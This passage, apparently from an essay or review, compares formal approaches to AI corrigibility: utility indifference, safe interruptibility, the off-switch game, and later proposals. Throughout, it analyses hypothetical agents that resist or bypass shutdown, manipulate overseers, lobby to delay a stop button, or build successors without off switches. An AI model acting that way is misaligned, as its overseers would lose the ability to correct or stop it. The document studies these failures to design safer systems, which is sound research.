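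The robot's values for g and b come from its model of the person, and it can't learn that model just by watching her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a person's behaviour reveals nothing about her reward function without assumptions about the kind of irrationality she shows. She may press the switch because she wants the robot to stop, or because she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Designers have to rule out the second explanation in advance, along with many less far-fetched ones.

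CHAI researchers themselves studied the effects of a wrong model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person giving a robot a long series of orders, each in a new situation. The robot uses the orders to estimate how much she cares about each feature of an action, then takes the action that is best by that estimate, even if she ordered a different one. In most of the simulations, there were ten possible actions, each with ten features, and the person occasionally made mistakes.

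If the robot's model lacked some features that the human cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could even do worse than one that followed every order. For example, a delivery robot whose model has no feature for noise might treat an order to drive slowly at night as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

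Some models make it impossible for a robot to obey certain orders. In one example from *Should Robots be Obedient?*, three actions have two features each, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). However the person weights the features, one of the outer actions is better than the middle one unless all three tie. A robot with this model will never follow an order to take the middle action. If that action were switching itself off, the robot would stay on however many times the person pressed the off switch.

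A robot's obedience also depends on how it learns the person's preferences. In theory, the best robot averages over all the preferences she might have, weighted by their probability. A cruder robot picks the single set of preferences that makes her orders most likely, and it has two properties that the best robot lacks. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows her first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences from orders would. It also acts the same if its designers misjudge how often she errs, because that mistake changes the scale of its estimates but not their ranking.

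"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also suggests a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing only that order. An adequate model should nearly always pass this check. If the model fails more often than that, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models lacked features and did no harm to the others.

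Carey describes a fault that the check misses. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the person take the good action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the bad one forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that until then designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience. Within a year of the first off-switch paper, a group from CHAI was therefore recommending more obedience than an ideal robot would show in theory.

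### When the person knows less, or asking has a cost

The person in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. They work at CHAI, and Russell is one of them. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant gets some code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

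| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. This is the only optimal pair of strategies, with an average of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75.

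She always acts rationally in this game, yet the assistant bypasses her. Given how she decides, the assistant would infer from a refusal that she has version 1.0, where legacy code works well. A press would make it more confident that it should have gone ahead.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, even if neither knows the full situation, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often. Letting one tell the other everything solves the problem, since the better-informed one can then decide alone, but limited communication can also make the assistant defer less.

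By assumption, this assistant shares the person's goals, so bypassing her is good for her on average. But she can't easily tell this assistant from one that bypasses her because its goals are wrong.

These models also assume that asking the human carries no penalty. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on this assumption. In the running example, a robot that is 99% sure of +10 gains only 0.2 by deferring to someone who never errs, so it stops asking once the penalty for a question exceeds 0.2.

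Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied this drawback in a model where the robot's uncertainty is what remains after it has learned from data. A person first tells the robot which of several options she prefers, such as different amounts of butter in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these answers, then compares a new recipe with her usual one. It can make the new recipe, do nothing or ask her.

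The Berkeley results hold if sending messages carries no penalty, but if it does, a robot that is certain about the objective won't defer even to a person who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of those tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, but it sometimes deferred when it kept even a rough measure of its uncertainty.

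They conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty. This is reasonable, but uncertainty is only a necessary condition for a robot to defer to a fallible person, not a sufficient one. The proofs also assume that the robot's prior is common knowledge, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Comparisons alone can never completely reveal the person's utility function, but the remaining uncertainty may not give the robot a reason to defer. If it knows which of two recipes she prefers but not how strongly, it has nothing to gain by asking her, since she might choose the wrong one.

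*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives the robot a different reason to defer. It leaves a trained AI agent unchanged and adds a layer that decides at every step whether to act alone or ask, while a human simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing. Both learn from repeated play, with rewards that can include penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing.

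The main theorem covers games in which a single function, the potential, measures what each player gains by changing their own strategy. If the agent gains by acting alone more often, the potential rises by the same amount. The potential is one part of the human's value. The other part also depends on the agent's behaviour, so the theorem further assumes that asking is a burden. Under these conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human.

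In a test on a grid with lava, the human knew nothing about the agent's task and, when overseeing, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the human near the lava and to act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without any safety violations. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They report fewer safety violations there too.

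Overman and Bayati extend the one-round game to a long interaction and no longer require the agent to be uncertain about what the human wants. But the designer has to set the costs and penalties correctly, and Overman and Bayati treat the conditions of their theorems as specifications for the designer to meet. If the designer leaves out a type of harm, the agent has no reason to ask about it, and the human can't intervene unless the agent asks.

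### Doubt that runs out

If the person's choices are informative and the robot's model is sound, her orders become less useful to the robot as it learns. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot became less obedient over time, until it followed only orders it would have chosen to carry out anyway. This took longer when the person made more mistakes, but the robot also gained more in the end by ignoring her.

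The robot can stop asking after a single approval. Suppose the action worth +10 or −20 comes up every day, always with the same value, and the person errs independently one time in ten. On the first day the robot asks and she says yes, which raises the odds that the action is good from 4:1 to 36:1, or about 97%. If she pressed the switch on the second day, the odds would only fall back to 4:1, and the action would still have an expected value of 4. The robot would favor the action whether or not she pressed the switch, so it has no reason to ask again.

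As the robot grows more confident, she has to be more reliable for it to defer to her. People want this from an assistant for routine jobs. It becomes dangerous if she presses the off switch on the second day because she has noticed something the robot's model doesn't cover. A robot that allowed for changing circumstances would keep some doubt, but its designers would have to build that in.

Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. It involves an AI that starts with several theories of what people want and believes that people know which one is right. In Alexander's version, the AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmers rush to switch it off, and it concludes that the first theory is wrong.

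Suppose, for illustration, that the AI scores 1 if it fully satisfies what people want, 0 if it pursues the wrong theory, and 0.6 if it is switched off and people are left to themselves. If it could only pick one of the two remaining theories or divide its effort between them, it would expect to score 0.5, so it would accept shutdown. But it could also stay on, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. If the studying lowers its score by 0.05, it can expect 0.95, so it resists being switched off even before it knows which theory is right, because it foresees that it will find out.

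If one of the AI's theories about what people want is correct, the outcome is good. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI asks which colour they like best and then fills the world with paperclips of that colour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn about colour, but no reason to let anyone correct the rest of its goal.

*Updated deference* considers two repairs. Designers could make the AI believe that people's behaviour can't reveal which theory is right. But people's actions would then have to be reasonably good according to all the remaining theories, and a more capable AI could probably find actions that are better according to all of them. Designers could also give the AI doubts that no observation could resolve. The AI would then average over the theories and treat the average as a fixed goal.

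Corrigibility seems to require an AI that expects its final conclusion to be wrong, even after taking that expectation into account. *updated deference* compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever of two cities they choose will be the wrong one. Nobody had turned the comparison into a working design.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this in the conclusion of the Berkeley paper, where they write that a robot with other sources of information about its objective might disable the switch, gather that information, and only then decide whether to act. They propose studying longer interactions and wrong models next.

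### The Berkeley replies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard it as a fault in itself when a robot that is certain of an action's value refuses to defer. If the robot really knows what the action is worth and expects the person to choose badly, they think it should prevent her mistake. In their view, the designer must make sure that the robot's uncertainty matches the real uncertainty about what its actions are worth, so that it stops deferring only when it has learned enough to be trusted.

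Russell defended a similar position in the 2022 exchange. He argued that the AI will always announce its plan and let people stop it, unless it is already certain what they will decide, in which case it is indifferent between asking and acting. If the plan is to stay on and observe, he argued, then either observing is guaranteed to be harmless and there is nothing to worry about, or the AI has a reason to ask first. His argument follows from the original theorem only if people never make mistakes, because a confident AI has an incentive to bypass a person who might make one.

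His other reply was that MIRI's argument ends with an AI completely certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers had given zero prior probability to every goal except covering the universe in paperclips of one colour or another. With a broad prior, he thought, the AI would move gradually towards the truth, asking permission and acting cautiously as it learned. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can be well before it is certain. He expected that, for any rule anyone knows how to write, the AI's average estimate at that point would be far from what people value.

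Russell also considered a prior that excludes the true goal but includes one so close that people would get 99.9% of the value they could have had. He thought this would probably be much better than people could manage without help. That is true if closeness is measured by results, as he measured it. Alexander had written that the AI would still resist shutdown if its goal differed from the human one by 0.1%, but he didn't specify how to measure the difference. A small change in a formula can change the results greatly, as with Carey's plus sign, and designers can inspect the formula much more easily than the results it will produce.

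Alexander declined to judge the dispute. He thought Yudkowsky was right if an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct, and that Russell was right otherwise.

The Berkeley replies don't meet the objection in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would accept correction when its designers had got its prior or its model of the person wrong. A robot that is rightly certain of its objective has no need to defer, but one that is wrongly certain reasons in the same way and can't tell from its calculations that it is wrong. Advising designers to match the robot's doubt to the real uncertainty doesn't help, because they can do this only if they get the prior and the model right.

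The replies do support the more limited claim that a robot with a broad prior and a reasonable model of people will accept correction early on, while pressing the off switch can still change its beliefs about the objective. Designers could use that time to find their mistakes. How much time they get depends on how fast the robot learns and whether it plans ahead, since a robot that predicts it will later become confident may resist correction from the start.

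Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might one day find a rule that reliably leads an AI to what people value, but he argued in Astral Codex Ten that even this "would not have solved corrigibility". People would have no need to switch off such an AI, but it still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

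## Continuation or reframing: the three formulations compared

Yudkowsky argued that an AI designed to do what people value may not let them correct it. The 2015 requirements are about correction. The table compares utility indifference, safe interruptibility and the off-switch game by those requirements, and by what each model assumes and can represent. As before, U_N is the programmers' untrusted first attempt at specifying their goals, and U_S rewards shutting down.

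| | Utility indifference (2015) | Safe interruptibility (2016) | Off-switch game (2016–17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Yes | Yes, whenever the override takes effect | Yes, if the robot has chosen to defer |
| 2. Do not prevent a press | Partly | Partly: interruptions don't teach the agent to avoid them | Only while the robot gains by deferring |
| 3. Do not cause a press | Partly | Partly: interruptions don't teach the agent to seek them | Only while the robot gains by deferring |
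| 4. Build only obedient successors | No | Not required | Not required |
| 5. Otherwise maximise U_N | Yes, on one reading | Yes, in the long run | There is no U_N |
| What the designers must get right | U_S | The reward function, though the proofs don't need this | The robot's prior and its model of the person |
| Does the agent foresee being stopped? | Yes, but it acts as if nobody will stop it | No | Yes |
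| Can the model represent manipulation? | Only as influence on the press | Only as an effect on the environment | No |
| Can the model represent successors? | Yes | Only as part of the environment | Not separately |

### Obeying the button

In the 2015 model, the agent chooses a second action after someone presses the button, and its utility function makes shutting down the best choice. In the later models, the agent has no such choice. Orseau and Armstrong's override replaces the agent's action whatever the agent would have preferred. The Berkeley robot's only decision is whether to let a person decide about switching it off. If it does and she switches it off, it stops.

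Soares and colleagues' first requirement was that the agent have an incentive to shut down. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper instead assumed an override that works regardless of the agent's incentives, and Berkeley's off-switch game made shutdown one of its rules. These assumptions are reasonable, since engineers do build overrides. But Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and an override alone could produce one. Orseau and Armstrong partly address this worry, because their agents also don't learn to avoid the override.

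Carey and Everitt's model again lets the agent decide whether to obey. The agent acts, the human gives an instruction, and the agent acts again, in the same order as in the 2015 formulation. A separate variable records whether the system and all its subagents have shut down. An agent can decide to obey and still fail to shut down fully because it has already built subagents that ignore the instruction. A person can also unplug the agent, whatever it decides. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that she doesn't ask to stop, and if she does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

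All three formulations meet the second and third requirements only in part, for different reasons. An indifferent agent will still build the mechanical arm that presses the button after bad luck. The 2016 guarantee covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, not reasons to resist interruption that it might get from elsewhere. Only the Berkeley robot has a positive reason to keep its switch working, and it loses that reason if it becomes certain of its plan or considers the person's judgement too unreliable.

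### Successors and manipulation

Neither later model treats successor agents as something the designer has to control. The ideal agent in Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper can learn any deterministic computable environment, which could include a second machine that the agent has built. But the override acts only on the agent's own choices, and the definition requires only that the agent come to act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

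In the 2015 construction example, a safely interruptible agent would therefore learn to leave out the feature that makes the machines halt, because that is the best policy if nobody ever interrupts. Safe interruptibility thus has the same fault that made utility indifference fail, although it isn't a fault under the 2016 definition.

It is less clear whether the Berkeley approach covers successors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, their robot could stand for "the sum total of all AI systems". Any successors would then be part of the robot, but this assumes that they defer for the same reasons it does, which the designer must ensure under the fourth requirement. Carey and Everitt write that the Berkeley approach meets all the criteria of the informal 2015 definition in some toy problems, and cite the off-switch paper. That paper does not model successors, so the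 claim requires extending the game to include them.

To sketch such an extension, suppose the robot is about to hand its task to a successor with the same beliefs, and can choose whether to give it a working off switch. In the earlier example, with an action worth +10 or −20, a successor that defers to a rational person earns 8 on average and one that simply acts earns 4. The robot would give up anything less than 4 units to include the switch, whereas the indifferent agent wouldn't give up even 0.01. This is probably the best argument that the Berkeley approach improves on indifference, but the usual conditions apply. A robot that thinks the person errs more than a third of the time would rather build the successor without a switch, and a robot with a wrong prior will pass it on to the successor.

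Manipulation is hard to represent in all three formulations. The 2015 model registers it only as a change in the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, so it counts some harmless behavior as manipulation. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, which may reassure the programmers and make a press less likely without manipulating anyone. The model also misses an agent that deceives its programmers about something unrelated to the button. In the 2016 model, an agent's actions can affect what its operators see and so whether they press the button, but no theorem covers this. The rules of the off-switch game give the robot no way to deceive the person.

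Carey and Everitt's own definition closes only part of the gap. It rules out using threats or deception to avoid shutdown, but it still allows an agent to manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cures cancer. People would have no reason to shut the agent down, because on balance it would be doing good.

### The normal goal, and what the designers have to get right

The fifth requirement fits the 2016 work best. A safely interruptible agent converges on the policy that would be optimal for its reward function if it were never interrupted, which is as close to "otherwise maximise U_N" as a learning agent can come.

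The off-switch game has no U_N. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the 2015 problem as one of adding something to a given utility function without otherwise affecting behaviour, and they remove the given function. They therefore give up the literal requirement that the agent otherwise maximise U_N. The purpose of that requirement was presumably to keep the agent useful, and they preserve this, because a robot that defers to a rational person serves her better than one that acts on its best guess. It is also odd to fault a robot for not maximising a function its own programmers distrust. Giving up U_N even removes the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements.

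The Berkeley design's advantage depends on more assumptions, because a wrong prior or a wrong model of the person can stop the robot from deferring. In the 2015 formulation, the programmers need only get U_S right and install the correction properly. The correction uses the agent's own probabilities, so the agent is indifferent to the button even if those probabilities are wrong. Indifference is therefore unusually tolerant of mistakes elsewhere in the system.

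The 2016 entry is the most likely to mislead, because Orseau and Armstrong say they assume a correct reward function but their proofs never use the assumption. The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa need rewards to be bounded but not correct. If the reward function were bad, the override would still work, but the agent would ignore interruptions when learning and continue to learn the bad policy. The operators couldn't use interruptions to fix the agent's goal. After each interruption, the agent would return to the wrong goal, and the model has no step in which the operators replace it.

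### Is safe interruptibility still the 2015 problem?

In their literature review, Carey and Everitt describe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for sequential decisions, which supports calling it a continuation. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also groups the two together in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, where he says both remove some shutdown incentives but fail to ensure honesty or obedient successors.

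The 2015 and 2016 formulations specify nearly the same behaviour. Before anyone presses the button, an indifferent agent acts as if nobody ever will. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that acts "as if it would never be interrupted again", however often people have interrupted it. Since the 2016 proofs also hold for a bad reward function, one could argue that the mathematics carries over to the 2015 setting and that only the motivation changed.

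The two methods reach this result by changing different parts of the agent. The indifferent agent has accurate beliefs about the button but altered values, while the safely interruptible agent keeps its original reward function and records or models interruptions differently. Orseau and Armstrong thus moved indifference from the agent's values to its picture of the world. This description is more exact than saying they moved it from planning to learning, which is true for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa but not for their ideal agent, which plans and ignores interruptions because none of the environments it considers contains any.

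Orseau and Armstrong's account of their problem supports reading it as a narrowing of the 2015 one. The phrase "a related but different problem" is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they are contrasting their question with designing reward functions and with keeping a robot safe while it learns, and don't mention the 2015 requirements there. But they also note that designers have to adjust a reward function when an agent finds an undesirable shortcut, and they treat this as outside their problem, whereas the purpose of the 2015 button was to let designers correct a goal that turned out to be wrong.

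"Narrowing" seems the better label. The 2015 problem was about agents that can reach their override and foresee its use. The 2016 agent can't reach its override and doesn't foresee its use, and Orseau and Armstrong got their theorems by leaving out those two abilities. They kept the older method's target, so anyone who gives most weight to method will see a continuation. But method was the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, and here the assumptions clearly support narrowing.

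### Does the off-switch game answer the 2015 question?

Berkeley arguably continued the work too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the key difference in their formulation is that the robot "knows that its estimate of utility may be incorrect". This seems like a first attempt at what Soares and colleagues ideally wanted, a system that understands it may be flawed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also discuss the 2015 paper under the heading "Corrigible Systems" and argue that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning naturally produces corrigible incentives.

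But they use the word more narrowly than the 2015 paper did. Their summary describes corrigible agents as those that allow themselves to be switched off, whereas the 2015 paper's informal definition also covered deception, repairing broken safety measures, and successors. The robot is also uncertain only about what the person wants, not about the rule it uses to infer this from her behaviour. Soares and colleagues had raised this objection in advance.

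Holtman's distinction between preference-learner corrigibility and button-corrigibility best supports calling the game a replacement. In the first type, an agent that learns can have a built-in goal of accepting feedback from people, including feedback that overrules earlier instructions. This gives "a type of corrigibility" in which nobody has to overcome the agent's incentive to protect its goal, because accepting the feedback already is its goal. The 2015 paper deals with button-corrigibility, where people press a button to change the agent's utility function even though the old function gave the agent reasons to object.

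The two types also fail differently. A learning agent has an incentive to manipulate people into amendments that make its goal easier to achieve, and an amendment might make the agent less willing to accept the next one. Holtman proposes adding the button type to learning agents as an emergency stop in case learning goes badly wrong. If one type can serve as a backup for the other, they are not two solutions to the same problem. He is more cautious about the Berkeley paper. He calls its approach "orthogonal" to his own but describes its subject as switching off an agent, so he doesn't deny that the two approaches are related.

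Carey and Everitt's chatbot example shows how much the two aims can differ. The chatbot manipulates the person's instruction and then does the opposite of what she says, but it still shuts down whenever it should because it has learned what she really values. The results are good, yet it fails the 2015 standard about as badly as a policy can, since her instructions control nothing. Nayebi proves more generally, for a version of the off-switch game, that a policy can meet the one-round requirements and still do harm on average, and that a policy can violate them and still do good on average.

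The Berkeley robot aims at a good result and accepts shutdown because, under the right conditions, shutdown achieves that result. This fits the definition of a replacement. The extension to successors suggests that the by-products of this aim could be quite valuable, perhaps better than anything indifference achieved, but they last only while the assumptions hold.

### What later researchers started from

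Holtman, Nayebi and the philosopher Elliott Thornley all work from the 2015 list or a shortened version of it. Nayebi sets it inside the Berkeley game. None of them aims to meet the 2016 definition.

Holtman stays closest to the original. His safety layer transforms the utility function of an existing maximiser, and he claims the resulting agents meet all five requirements and a sixth of his own. They also gain an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer. His proofs cover what he calls non-hostile universes, since a hostile one might contain forces strong enough to break any safety feature.

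Holtman illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. A petrol car earns the agent 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or it can build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its capacity on lobbying for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after six steps. Without the safety layer, the agent used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the press. Holtman then varied the value of an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied for delay when the value was below 2 and for an earlier press when it was above 2. It didn't lobby only when the value was exactly 2. Soares and colleagues had found the same two thresholds for a fixed shutdown reward, but here they nearly coincide. Following Armstrong, Holtman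 has the agent compute the balancing amount itself at the moment of the press.

Carey and Everitt list Holtman's work among the indifference methods and say that such agents may have no incentive to avoid creating incorrigible subagents, which contradicts his claim about the fourth requirement. But they cite the 2015 paper for this, which predates his construction, so it doesn't identify a mistake in his proof. Holtman himself raises a more damaging problem, reporting that a later paper of his describes an agent that provably meets every one of these requirements but is still less corrigible than people would want. This suggests that the list is only a minimum, as Soares and colleagues had presented it.

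Thornley's 2024 version of the problem is shorter and leaves out successors. As David Thorstad summarises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Pursuing goals competently is a weaker requirement than maximising U_N exactly, so the agent can spend some effort on staying obedient.

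Thornley proves a theorem about agents that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. He assumes, among other things, that their preferences are transitive, that they plan by working backwards from their predicted later choices, and that they don't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. If such an agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one.

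One way out is an agent that has no preference either way. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they don't care how long they run. They tested this in small gridworlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones its shutdown. Their measure of neutrality is

−Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

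where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that brings about each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game nine times in ten scores 0.47. A second measure, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this greatly reduces what the agent achieves. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game a hundred. An agent that chooses the length at random and then collects everything gets a perfect score for usefulness, but it averages 50.5 coins where an ordinary agent would get 100. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure isn't usefulness in the everyday sense. The test also shows a limit to the agent's safety. An agent with no preference about length has no incentive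 to postpone its shutdown, but in a game like this one it still does so about half the time. That would satisfy the 2015 wording, which is about incentives, but the operator might still find it unacceptable.

Thorstad's other objection draws on Berkeley's off-switch game. He says Thornley's theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down. A shutdown request, he argues, gives the agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about avoiding disasters may then prefer to stop. He also thinks an agent that cares about human preferences would mind disobeying an order, which would violate the assumption about tampering. His opponents could reply by assuming an agent that is badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but he thinks they would have to defend that assumption.

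The main question is which agent a designer should prepare for. Thorstad asks whether the difficulty of shutdown supports the claim that AI threatens human existence, so it is fair to demand evidence that such confused agents are likely. Soares and colleagues wanted a safeguard against an error in the agent's goals, and a safeguard has to work once the error has happened, however unlikely it was beforehand.

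Other work now combines the two lines directly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from a Berkeley-style game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences, and attaches a shutdown instruction to every act, with 1 for shutdown and 0 otherwise. The machine can set the value to 0 to block its shutdown or to 1 to cause it. These moves correspond to the second and third requirements. The robot in the original game could also bypass the person or switch itself off, but here the shutdown instruction is separate from the choice of task. One condition is that preferences between tasks must not depend on preferences about shutdown, or the reverse. The "non-Archimedean" utilities of the title are scales on which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another.

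Nayebi gets a similar effect with weights, and he makes the largest claim, "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". He uses the version of the game where neither side sees everything, and lets the machine send messages. The machine's utility is a weighted sum of five terms: waiting for the human's decision, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that earlier terms always take priority over later ones. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and every irreversible action incurs the full penalty, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Waiting instead of acting then gains 14 points, while the machine could gain at most 13 from truthfulness, impact and the task together.

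Nayebi's proposal uses the Berkeley game but gives the machine a different reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot waits because it can learn from the person's answer. Nayebi's machine waits because waiting scores highest, so it defers even if it is certain of its plan and expects the person to judge badly. That removes the main weakness of the original, but the machine now asks before every action. Carey and Everitt, discussing their own definition, concede that constant supervision may be impractical.

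Nayebi also restates the fifth requirement with a small change, calling U_N the "intended" utility function where Soares and colleagues had called it potentially flawed. His obedience result doesn't depend on this difference, because the task has the lowest weight. But his guarantee that the machine does people no harm on average also requires an overseer who shuts it down whenever continuing looks worse than stopping.

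He motivates the five terms with a proof that no single reward function can meet all the requirements across a class of environments in which a machine can tamper with its own reward. But a weighted sum is itself a single number, so if his design escapes the proof, it is presumably because of what the terms measure, such as whether the machine waited, rather than how many there are. He doesn't offer the framework as ready for current language models, since developers would first have to find ways to learn the five terms. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a hacked machine will ever misbehave.

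The one-round game has no successors, so Nayebi adds a version with many rounds in which the machine can create copies and subagents. He claims that this version also meets the fourth requirement, because he defines the action that creates a subagent so that the subagent inherits the same five terms. A developer could enforce this for copies of the machine's own program. But the agent in the 2015 example was writing control software for heavy construction machines, and it could do that without using an action labelled as creating a subagent. Nayebi's penalty for irreversible effects might catch some of these cases, but whether it caught the construction machines would depend on which effects the designers had thought to measure.
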